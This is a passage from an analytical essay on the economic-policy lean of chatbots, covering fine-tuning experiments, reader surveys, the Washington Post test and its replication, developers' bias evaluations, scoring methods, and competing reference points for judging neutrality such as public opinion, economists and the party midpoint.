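The result of training on balanced answers is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 moved slightly to the right, and Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. But the model scored 0.50 on new economics questions, exactly the middle of the scale, so it may just have learned to be neutral. Because it started left of centre, that would also have moved it to the right.

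When the experiment was repeated on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, right-leaning answers moved the model 0.04 to the right, but balanced answers moved it 0.06. The right-leaning content therefore had no rightward effect compared with the balanced version. The left-leaning answers had a clear effect (+0.09), and the choices between two options came out in the expected order. The evidence from Gemma is therefore good for left-leaning training and mixed for right-leaning training. The researchers trained each version of GPT-4.1 only once, so their margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

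### Which explanation fits commercial models

Comparing open models before and after tuning gives some indirect evidence. Faulborn and colleagues found that models scored close to zero before instruction tuning and further left after it, which suggests that the lean comes from tuning. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned left before tuning, which suggests that the lean comes from the pretraining text. Both results could be right, because untuned models follow instructions poorly and often give inconsistent answers, which average out near zero even if there is a weak underlying lean.

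Research on geopolitical views supports the idea that the economic lean comes from tuning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined these views in models from seven developers. For six of them, tuning moved the answers towards the developer's own country or region, and the untuned models were often much more neutral. Economic views may not follow the same pattern, but the study shows that tuning can add preferences that were weak or absent before.

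*The Neutral Mask* (2026) questions whether there is a lean to explain. The study's tuned model gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 prompts when it was free to hedge, so the left lean in earlier research may be a product of forced choice. Röttger and colleagues also found that models often argue both sides if the prompt allows it. However, this does not explain why models that are forced to choose mostly pick the left-leaning answer.

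The fine-tuning experiments show how easily someone can shift a finished model's economic answers. They cannot show how GPT-4.1 came to lean left, because OpenAI had already completed its training before Graham and colleagues changed it. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same model several times, leaving out or rebalancing one source of data each time. They could do this with OLMo 3, whose training data are largely public, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do it for their own models.

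## What deployed chatbots write when asked about economic policy

When chatbots answer policy questions in their own words, they present both sides more often than they can on questionnaires, but most still lean left by American standards. How far they lean depends on the length of the answer and the instructions given with the question. There is much less evidence on economic answers alone, because most published results combine taxes and wages with subjects such as the death penalty and transgender rights.

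### How American readers judge the answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans whether the answers were slanted and in which direction. They averaged these judgements into a score for each model. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, all from head-to-head comparisons, or about 18 per person and at least 250 for each of the 720 combinations of model and question.

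The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. One economic question, in Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, was whether the minimum wage should "be significantly increased or remain at its current level". This is closer to what a user might type than a Likert item, but it still suggests only two options. An answer that favours $10 an hour, where the CBO expected practically no job losses, but opposes $15 would fit neither.

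*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

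These figures pool all the topics, so they do not show how readers judged the answers on the minimum wage. According to Entrepreneur, readers saw a left slant in OpenAI o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics. The study's abstract gives 24 of 30 for a widely used model it does not name. With at most six exceptions, these answers probably looked left-leaning on most of the economic topics too.

Slant here means the reader's impression of an answer. Someone can rate an answer as left-leaning and agree with every word of it, so a perceived slant does not mean that a model's policy positions are far from the public's. Readers may also mistake an accurate statement for a slanted one. School vouchers were among the topics, and 90 per cent of the economists on Booth's panel who took a side thought that vouchers would make most students better off. A chatbot that reported this correctly could easily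 strike readers as right-leaning. Hall accepts the general point, and told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

Westwood and his colleagues also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". Readers found them better and less slanted, and were more likely to say they would consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab adds that the drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans.

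On the minimum wage, such an instruction may make an answer more accurate as well as more acceptable, since economists are split almost evenly. On tariffs, it could make an answer less accurate. An answer that calls the effect of tariffs on general welfare "complex" and gives each side equal space would sound neutral to many readers but hide that 95 per cent of American economists broadly agree about that effect.

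The three researchers repeated the exercise with the models available in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that readers again saw a left slant in every major model except Gemini, and that they now saw the strongest slant in Grok. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party, which suggests that most users do not want a chatbot to take their side.

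### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models and classified each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The percentages below are from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column converts them into numbers of answers, assuming each model answered 30 questions once, which fits the percentages.

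| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (%) | Answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 21 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7 | 2 |

Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and Claude in 57 per cent. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer once. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of Arya, Claude and Grok means little, because only three answers separate them.

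Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The direction of its lean seems to depend on the questions. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left.

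GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which one public insurer pays everyone's medical bills. Both answers favour government intervention, but neither follows directly from what economists believe. Economists expect a higher top tax rate to raise revenue, which doesn't mean they endorse one. Most of them also think universal health insurance would raise welfare, but a country can provide it through many competing insurers.

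The Post's labels follow American party politics, so they do not always match the economic axis. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, objects that the Post scored scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning because the current Republican Party supports tariffs. On the economic axis, that answer is market-oriented. A model that favours taxing the rich and abolishing tariffs in its answers would get two left-leaning marks, even though the answers point in opposite economic directions. GPT-5.5's 80 per cent therefore does not measure how often it favours the state over the market.

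Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports the companies' replies. Google said that it builds Gemini not to favour any ideology, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the company works to measure and reduce bias.

### What changes without the word limit

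A stronger reply is that the test does not resemble normal use. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. The LessWrong essay reports a replication that removed these instructions in stages, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) |
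|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| No instructions at all | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| No instructions, and no "fringe" questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

The last row includes only questions where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. According to the essay, most conservatives would also reject a ban on labour unions, which the Post had treated as the right-leaning position. A model that defends the right to join a union is therefore not taking sides in a current American dispute.

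According to the essay, instructions with no political content can raise GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers from 15.8 to 80 per cent. This overstates their effect, because the 15.8 per cent figure excludes some of the questions. On the full set, the instructions raise the share from 34 to 80 per cent. The 34 and 15.8 per cent figures are consistent with five answers to each of 30 questions before the exclusion and 19 after it. In that case, GPT-5.5 would have given one-sided answers to the 11 excluded questions about 65 per cent of the time (36 of 55) without the instructions.

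Even so, a drop of 46 points is large, and it could easily arise on an economic question. A fair answer on the minimum wage has to mention higher pay for most low-wage workers, job losses for some, and the size of the increase, which is hard to do in thirty words. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have contributed, since an essay usually argues for one side, although the measured effect was within the margin of error.

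Short answers still show which argument a model gives when it has room for only one. A user who reads only the opening lines of a long reply may get much the same impression as from a short answer.

The lean also persisted when the models wrote at length. For the essay, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored the answers again, this time on which side came out better overall. On the remaining questions, 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, although only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 was even-handed in 81.1 per cent of its answers and centre-left in 15.8 per cent. So GPT-5.5 usually gave both sides and then tended to favour the left one, which the Post's method would have counted as balance.

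### What the developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own bias evaluations in late 2025. Neither company breaks down its results by economic topic, and they define bias so differently that their figures are not comparable.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On the minimum wage, the charged versions might be "Why do greedy bosses get away with starvation pay?" and "Why do politicians keep killing jobs with wage laws?" (invented examples). Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

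- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Bias was rare on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts produced more of it than charged conservative ones. However, the score does not show the direction of bias. A chatbot that agrees with both an angry socialist and an angry libertarian scores badly without leaning either way, and a low score does not rule out a slight but constant preference for higher taxes.

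OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether six models help both political sides equally. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of text from opposite positions, for example about Democratic and Republican health-care policies. A model scores badly if it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

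This test is useful to someone who wants help with a speech against rent control. It is less useful to someone who wants to ask whether rent control is a good idea, because most of the prompts already state which side the answer should take. A model can argue well for either side on request and still favour one when the prompt doesn't specify a side. Grok scored 96 per cent on this test, but at about the same time American readers judged its answers to neutral questions the most left-slanted among the major models.

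Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. A 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, again includes a section on political bias and even-handedness. Regular reporting makes it easier to follow a developer's models over time, but only on the measures the developer has chosen.

Hall objects to developers grading their own models, because a model may miss a bias it shares and the public has little reason to trust a company's verdict on its own product. The objection applies to both evaluations, since GPT-5 thinking graded OpenAI's models, including itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a set of models that also included itself. However, Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test, and two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models.

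### Three ways to score a written answer

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a paragraph about taxes has to be interpreted to determine what position it takes. Researchers use human readers, other models or word counts to do this, and these methods can produce different results for the same text.

Human readers show how an answer comes across to the people it is for, but Harrison notes that surveys as large as the one by Westwood and his colleagues are currently too expensive to run regularly. Readers also disagree with each other. In a similar exercise run by Anthropic, people grading pairs of answers agreed 85 per cent of the time.

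Models are cheaper and more consistent graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of pairs, but this overstates their consistency because about 90 per cent of the pairs passed. Two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Corrected for chance, the models' agreement is a kappa of about 0.56.

The graders' disagreements also followed a pattern. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which one reply in a pair only noted that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked, and GPT-5 passed the pair while Claude failed it. The choice of grader affected Llama 4's score most. On an economic question, a lenient grader would accept "people disagree about wealth taxes" as a match for a detailed argument in favour of a wealth tax.

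Agreement between models also does not show that they judge slant as people do. Hall reports that models' ratings of slant often diverge from those of American readers. If GPT-5 and Claude both rate a higher minimum wage as moderate, they can agree perfectly and both miss a slant that a Republican reader would notice. The graders in the LessWrong replication may have the same weakness, although GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. That result shows that a model can apply a simple rule about which arguments are present, but judging which side comes out better is harder.

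Counting words doesn't require a judge. Rozado identified 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use disproportionately and 1,000 that Republicans do, then looked for them in text written by chatbots. "Minimum wage" is one of the Democratic terms, so the sentence "The minimum wage prices young people out of work, so Congress should abolish the minimum wage" adds two to the Democratic count, although hardly any Democrat would say it.

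Counting single words such as "growth" and "inequality" leads to the same kind of mistake, as two invented answers show.

| Answer | "Inequality" | "Growth" | What the count suggests | What the answer argues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wealth tax would barely reduce inequality, and inequality is the wrong target anyway." | 2 | 0 | Intervention-oriented | Market-oriented |
| "Growth that never reaches workers is worth little, so fair pay should come before growth." | 0 | 2 | Market-oriented | Intervention-oriented |

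Word counts make more sense for newspapers, where researchers first used them. An editor's choice to run many stories about the minimum wage may reflect the paper's politics. With a chatbot, the user usually chooses the subject, and any answer to a question about the minimum wage will contain the phrase, whichever side it takes. Word counts can still reveal differences between models that answer identical prompts, since the question affects all of them roughly equally, but they cannot establish what a neutral count would be.

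Researchers could score answers on economic policy better by separately recording the effects each answer predicts, the weight it gives them and the policy it recommends. They have not yet used any of the three methods this way. For example, GPT-5.5's answer on single-payer health care supports the policy, but the label "left-leaning" doesn't show whether that support is based on a prediction of lower costs or on giving more weight to coverage.

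### Why the app and the programming interface can differ

Researchers mostly test chat models through a programming interface, which usually omits the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model in the consumer app. Anthropic instructs Claude in its own app to avoid volunteering political opinions and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic says these instructions can make a substantial difference, though Claude does not always follow them. Businesses that use Claude through the interface can leave them out and configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A trade union and a taxpayers' association could therefore configure the same model to give their members opposite advice on a wealth tax.

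System prompts also complicate the published comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude with its app's system prompt, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Part of Claude's lead of five or six points over GPT-5 may come from the prompt, although Gemini had the highest score without one. The LessWrong replication removed the Post's instructions and put none in their place, whereas app users get the developer's instructions, so its 34 per cent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT users see a one-sided answer. The true figure could well be lower, since a simple request for neutrality reduced the slant that readers perceived in the study by Westwood and his colleagues.

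Apps can also search the web before they answer. A reply about a new tariff may then depend as much on which articles the search returns as on the model's training. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. Brookings found that Truth Search scored left of centre while citing only conservative outlets, which suggests that sources alone do not determine an answer's political slant.

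Finally, people using a chat app often send several messages in one conversation. If someone complains about their landlord for ten minutes and then asks about rent control, the earlier messages are a good indication of which answer would please them. Anthropic's evaluation covers only single replies to short prompts, and the Post also asked its questions without any earlier conversation. Charged wording in a single prompt was enough to make the answers of OpenAI's models less balanced, so a long one-sided conversation might shift an answer about economic policy more than any of these tests can detect.

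## Which reference point is appropriate

Researchers can reach different conclusions about whether a chat model's economic answer is biased, depending on whether they compare it with public opinion, economists' opinion or the midpoint between parties. Taking no position is another possible standard, but a model can meet it and still favour one side through the facts it chooses. None of these standards works for a whole policy question. It makes more sense to judge claims about a policy's expected effects against evidence and economists' views, and to judge the rest of the answer by whether it openly describes the different weights people give to competing considerations.

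### One answer scored three ways

Responses to a "Buy American" question show how much the choice of reference point matters. Sapienza and Zingales asked the public and Booth's panel of economists whether they agreed that "Buy American" rules for federal purchases have a significant positive impact on US manufacturing employment. Among the public, 76 per cent agreed and 9 per cent were uncertain, leaving 15 per cent who disagreed. Among the economists, 11 per cent agreed, 31 per cent were uncertain or had no opinion, and 57 per cent disagreed.

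Scoring "agree" as +1, "uncertain" as 0 and "disagree" as −1 gives the public an average of 0.76 − 0.15 = +0.61 and the economists an average of 0.11 − 0.57 = −0.46. Positive scores are intervention-oriented. Both main US parties have backed Buy American rules in office. Barack Obama's 2009 stimulus included one, Donald Trump signed the "Buy American and Hire American" order in 2017, and in 2021 Joe Biden signed a law extending the rules to more infrastructure projects. If support for the policy counts as agreement with the statement, the midpoint between the parties is +1.

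**bias = model's score − score of the reference point**

| Model's answer | Compared with the public (+0.61) | Compared with economists (−0.46) | Compared with the party midpoint (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (+1) | +0.39 | +1.46 | 0 |
| Uncertain (0) | −0.61 | +0.46 | −1 |
| Disagree (−1) | −1.61 | −0.54 | −2 |

A model might answer that the rules protect jobs at firms that sell to the government but raise costs for other manufacturers, so the overall effect is unclear. This answer counts as "uncertain", which is more market-oriented than the public's view but more interventionist than economists' views. A model that agrees looks perfectly neutral compared with the parties, but its answer is further from the economists' views than "uncertain" or disagreement would be.

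The measured bias also depends on the scoring method. "Disagree" was the economists' most common answer, but it still looks market-oriented when compared with their average answer, because so many of them were uncertain. Gürdal and Torul's method compares answers with the modal vote, so it would give "Disagree" a bias of zero.

### Public opinion

The best argument for using the public as the reference point is democratic. Voters decide how much to tax and whom to help, and they need no training in economics to know how much they care about inequality. If millions of people consult a chatbot whose answers lean away from what most of them think, its developer gains political influence that nobody voted for.

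The case for matching public opinion is much less convincing on questions about a policy's effects. If most people are wrong about how "Buy American" rules affect employment, a model that matches their views will repeat the mistake to users who want to know the answer.

Poll results also depend on the options offered. Voice of the People, a US non-profit that studies public opinion, compares two questions about taxes on Americans earning more than $250,000. In a 2017 poll that asked whether people favoured an increase, 77 per cent did, including 61 per cent of Republicans. When people could say that rates should rise, stay the same or fall, 58 per cent chose a rise, and Republicans no longer supported one. A model that backed the increase in 70 per cent of its runs would be 7 points less supportive than the public by the first poll and 12 points more supportive by the second.

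Developers also have to choose which public to use as the reference point. A chatbot with users in Russia and the United States cannot match public opinion in both countries where it differs, and a global average would match neither.

A defender of public opinion can accept all this about effects and still use the public's weights as the standard. However, an ordinary poll measures only people's overall view of a policy, so finding the weights would require separate questions. It is also unclear what matching the public would mean in a single conversation. If 58 per cent of people favour a tax increase, a model that copies the majority leaves out everyone else. A model that copies the whole spread of opinion would recommend the increase to 58 out of 100 users and give the other 42 different advice, for reasons unrelated to them. Telling each user how opinion divides would be more useful.

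OpenAI has used public opinion in a more limited way. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its own rules. Participants largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some where they did not. People who disagree about a wealth tax may well agree on how a chatbot should discuss one, so this seems a better use of a survey than deciding what the chatbot should recommend. A sample of this size still can't represent each country separately.

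### Economists' opinion

Economists have a stronger claim than the public to be the reference point for questions about a policy's effects. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher top tax rate would bring in more revenue will learn more from a nearly unanimous panel of economists than from a public opinion poll.

Critics can object that the best-known panel is small, comes from a few elite universities and leans to one side politically. Sapienza and Zingales partly answer the political objection by comparing the panel with members of the public who called themselves Democrats and had at least moderate trust in markets, a group whose political attitudes were very similar to the panel's. This group's opinions on the 19 policy statements still differed from the panel's by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 35 for the public as a whole, so politics, measured this way,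 explains only about a seventh of the gap. The adjustment is rough because it relies on a few questions about attitudes, and politics probably matters more on items such as the minimum wage, where economists disagree with each other.

A model that cites economists also needs to report the question they answered. The panel agreed almost unanimously that the 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment, but was divided on its costs and benefits. Sapienza and Zingales warn that someone could manipulate the public by presenting only the first vote, since many people will take it as a verdict on the whole policy. A chatbot would do the same if a user asked whether the stimulus was worth the money and the chatbot replied only that economists agree it created jobs.

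Economists have no special authority on how to distribute income. Lionel Robbins made the classic argument for this in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that economists can observe that a person prefers one thing to another, but not how one person's satisfaction compares with someone else's. The claim that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one may be a good basis for policy, but in Robbins's view it is an ethical assumption rather than a scientific finding.

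Suppose a tax takes $1,000 from someone with an income of $200,000. After administrative costs and weaker incentives to work, $900 reaches someone with an income of $20,000. If every dollar counts equally, the transfer causes a net loss of $100. If equal percentage changes in income count equally, the recipient's gain of 4.5 per cent is worth nine times the taxpayer's loss of 0.5 per cent. An economist can estimate how much money is lost in the transfer, but that estimate doesn't determine which of the two rules to use.

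Many economists would reply that surveys now give some evidence of how one person's well-being compares with another's. These surveys help only if a score of 7 out of 10 means the same thing to different people. Even a perfect measure would not settle whether a government should maximise total well-being, put the worst-off first or protect what people have earned.

### The midpoint between parties

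A model whose answers fall halfway between the main parties' positions gives supporters of each party the same reason to trust it. This is attractive for a product that both sides use, and it requires no judgement about which side is right.

The midpoint is not neutral, though. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are themselves a political position. The midpoint also moves whenever a party changes its position. If one of the two US parties turned against "Buy American" rules, the midpoint in the earlier example would drop from +1 to 0. An "uncertain" answer would then count as neutral instead of market-oriented, although neither the model nor the evidence had changed.

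A midpoint can also lie between a true claim and a false one. Suppose one party expects a small increase in the top tax rate to raise $20 billion and the other expects it to lose $20 billion. A model at the midpoint would predict no change in revenue, although economists overwhelmingly expect a gain. A party could also move this "neutral" answer by exaggerating. If the second party claimed a loss of $60 billion, the midpoint would become a loss of $20 billion. Fisher and colleagues use "both-sidesism" for a related mistake, in which a model gives a less credible view the same standing as a credible one.

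A model can treat both sides evenly without taking a position halfway between them. It can write equally good speeches for and against a higher minimum wage, and check both sides' figures with the same care. Anthropic's paired prompts test roughly this. Evenness is a good standard for how a model treats its users, but it can't determine what the model should tell them about tax revenue.

### Taking no position

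A model can also leave the conclusion to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy". This argument is strongest on questions about how much weight to give competing values, where the model's answer has no more authority than the user's. It also supports caution when one model talks to millions of people, because even a slight push in the same direction could add up.

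However, the choice and order of facts can affect a reader's impression even when a model gives no recommendation. For example, two replies about a $15 minimum wage could use the same CBO report, but one might open with the workers who would get higher pay and the other with those who would lose their jobs.

Even a single fact can sound like an argument. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If a model replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may take this as support for 30 per cent. Similarly, a reply that the US minimum wage has not risen since 2009 can sound like a case for raising it.

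Refusals can make a model biased overall even when each one looks neutral. For example, a model might answer every question about the costs of regulation but decline questions about its benefits. A model that declines one obvious question may also still be biased on others. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all of them rated both parties at 50 or did not answer, but most of the same chatbots leaned left on the rest of the questions.

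### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that perfect neutrality is impossible but argue that a model can come closer to it. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight approximations of neutrality, which the table applies to the question "Should there be a wealth tax?"

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
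|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model explains what a wealth tax is | The reply may frustrate the user or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labelled answer can still persuade |
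| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer | The answer ignores the user's circumstances and may itself be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | The answer matches the user's own politics | Users hear what they already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users who know of a bias may still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers can confuse them |

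These reference points cannot all be combined. A model following uniform neutrality gives a socialist and a libertarian the same answer about a wealth tax, while one following reflective neutrality gives them different answers. Most users would probably call only one of these approaches neutral, and they might disagree about which.

For questions of political opinion, Fisher and colleagues prefer that a model present all reasonable views or label its bias. They tested models on 150 questions in 20 formats, with 40 of the questions taken from the Political Compass Test. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling it in 8.1 per cent of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8 per cent.

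GPT-4o's result is less reassuring than it looks because GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and humans checked only 15 answers per dataset, with 75 per cent agreement. More importantly, an answer can present several views and still make one sound better, as GPT-5.5's longer answers usually did in the LessWrong replication.

Fisher and colleagues also suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's biases. It would show economic and social views separately and have different versions for different countries. Such a label would be more useful than the single scores that most studies publish, but someone would still have to choose the reference point for each number.

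### Dividing the question

A better approach is to treat the two parts of a policy opinion separately, the effects someone expects and the weights they give those effects. For expected effects, the reference point should be the published evidence, with economists' votes as a guide to how specialists read it. There are no correct weights to compare a model with, so the model should explain which priorities lead to which conclusion and leave the choice to the user.

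Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva notes that people may disagree about income taxes because they expect different economic effects, assess the costs and benefits to themselves and those they care about differently, or have different ideas of what is fair.

On the "Buy American" item, the divided standard gives a fairly clear result. The statement is only about employment, so public opinion and party positions don't matter. Of the economists who took a side, 83 per cent disagreed (57 / 68.5). An answer that the effect is uncertain would be within the range of expert opinion, but it should add that most economists who took a side doubted there was a significant gain. Whether the government should keep the rules is a different question, because someone who worries about relying on foreign suppliers in a war could favour them even if they created no jobs. A model can include this argument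 without recommending the rules.

On the minimum wage, a model can use a break-even figure to show how the answer depends on the weight given to job losses and pay rises. Using CBO's 2019 estimates for a $15 minimum, it could explain that the policy looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks a lost job is less than about 13 times as bad as a pay rise is good. The user can then decide whether they think a lost job is worse than that.

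The other reference points are still useful here. Polls show which priorities are common, so that a model does not leave out one that many people hold. Swapping the party names in a prompt shows whether a model treats the two sides differently.

The divided standard also separates two faults that a single score combines. A model that predicts the effects of minimum wages accurately but always concludes that the minimum should rise is biased in how it weighs priorities, while one that presents the priorities fairly but plays down job losses is biased in its predictions. The standard also helps with the question that Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness experiment left open. By this standard, a lean that appears because a model predicts effects more accurately is not a bias, but a lean in how it ranks equality and growth is one, whatever the cause.

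### When economists disagree about effects

The evidence often gives a range instead of a single number. CBO's likely range for job losses from a $15 minimum wage was zero to 3.7 million. At 3.7 million, the break-even weight drops from 13 to 4.6 (17.0 million pay rises / 3.7 million lost jobs). If no jobs are lost, the pay rises outweigh the job losses whatever weight is used.

This shows users whether they need to care about the economists' dispute. Someone who considers a lost job three times as bad as a pay rise is good would support the policy anywhere in this range. Someone who puts the figure at ten would support it at the central estimate of 1.3 million and oppose it at 3.7 million, so for them the disagreement among economists is decisive. (As in the earlier example, this holds the number of pay rises fixed.)

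A model that reported only the central estimate would hide the disagreement among economists. Saying only that "economists disagree" would be accurate but not very helpful, because it would leave out how large the disagreement is and for whom it matters.

A model that reports the literature faithfully will also repeat any bias in what journals publish. It can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by stating where an estimate comes from and how uncertain it is. The alternative reference points are no less exposed to this bias, since voters and parties learn about policies partly from the same research.

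### When facts and values are hard to separate

Words such as "fair" and "excessive" combine a description with a judgement. Suppose one household earns $50,000 and pays $5,000 in tax, and another earns $500,000 and pays $150,000. The richer household earns ten times as much and pays 30 times as much tax, and it has nearly eight times as much left ($350,000 compared with $45,000). Someone who thinks fairness means equal tax rates will say the richer household pays too much, while someone who looks at what each has left may say it pays too little.

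People who cite the tax the rich pay and people who cite the income they have left are both right about the numbers. If a user asks whether the rich pay their fair share, the divided standard therefore requires a model to explain the main meanings of "fair" and give the relevant figure for each. A model that gave only one of these figures would be applying one definition of fairness without telling the user.

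If a safety rule costs $900 million and prevents 100 deaths each year, it costs $9 million per death prevented. Whether the rule is "excessive" likewise depends on how much society should pay to save a life, and perhaps on whether shareholders, workers or customers bear the cost. The cost and the number of deaths prevented are factual questions, although engineers and economists may disagree about both.

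The separation is never complete, because values also affect which facts seem worth mentioning. An answer on rent control that covers rents and construction but not how long tenants can stay in their homes gives no weight to stability. The divided standard makes such choices easier to see but does not eliminate them. Developers can check for such omissions by showing an answer to people on both sides and asking whether it leaves out any effect they care about. This is an easier question than whether the answer is slanted, because readers can name the missing effect and the developer can look for evidence on it.

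### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's rules come close to setting separate standards for factual and moral questions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions (OpenAI's example is whether the Earth is flat). On moral questions (its example is whether euthanasia should be legal), models should give relevant context without taking a stance, except where fundamental human rights are at stake. Most economic policy questions contain a factual part and a moral part, so a model has to apply both rules in one answer.

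When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants models to allocate attention to them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two reference points can conflict. For example, many members of the public believe that "Buy American" rules increase manufacturing employment, but few economists do. The rule does not specify whose acceptance counts or which reference point should prevail.

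OpenAI also gives a sample answer on whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The answer states that higher taxes can generate significant revenue for public services, then that they may have unintended consequences and that opponents suggest they could discourage investment or drive wealth abroad. It ends by describing the decision as a balance between revenue, economic impact and values.

This answer leans slightly towards intervention relative to the midpoint between parties, because it states the main benefit as a fact and attributes most of the costs to opponents. The evidence partly justifies treating them differently, since economists are nearly unanimous that a small increase would raise revenue but less certain about the damage to growth. The answer's main weakness is that it gives no numbers. A rise of one percentage point and a rise of 30 points would get the same reply, and users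 learn nothing about how large the benefits or costs might be.

Users and businesses can override these defaults and ask for a particular viewpoint, which resembles Fisher and colleagues' reflective neutrality. ChatGPT itself is an exception, where OpenAI does not want outside parties to introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

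Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for the company's general-access models, though some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The clearest rule for economic questions is the Claude app's instruction to give several perspectives where there is no consensus, which implies that the reference point is agreement among informed people. Claude could then say plainly that tariffs usually reduce general welfare, while giving several views on whether to protect steelworkers anyway. But Claude still has to judge whose agreement counts, because there is a consensus on trade among economists but not among the public.

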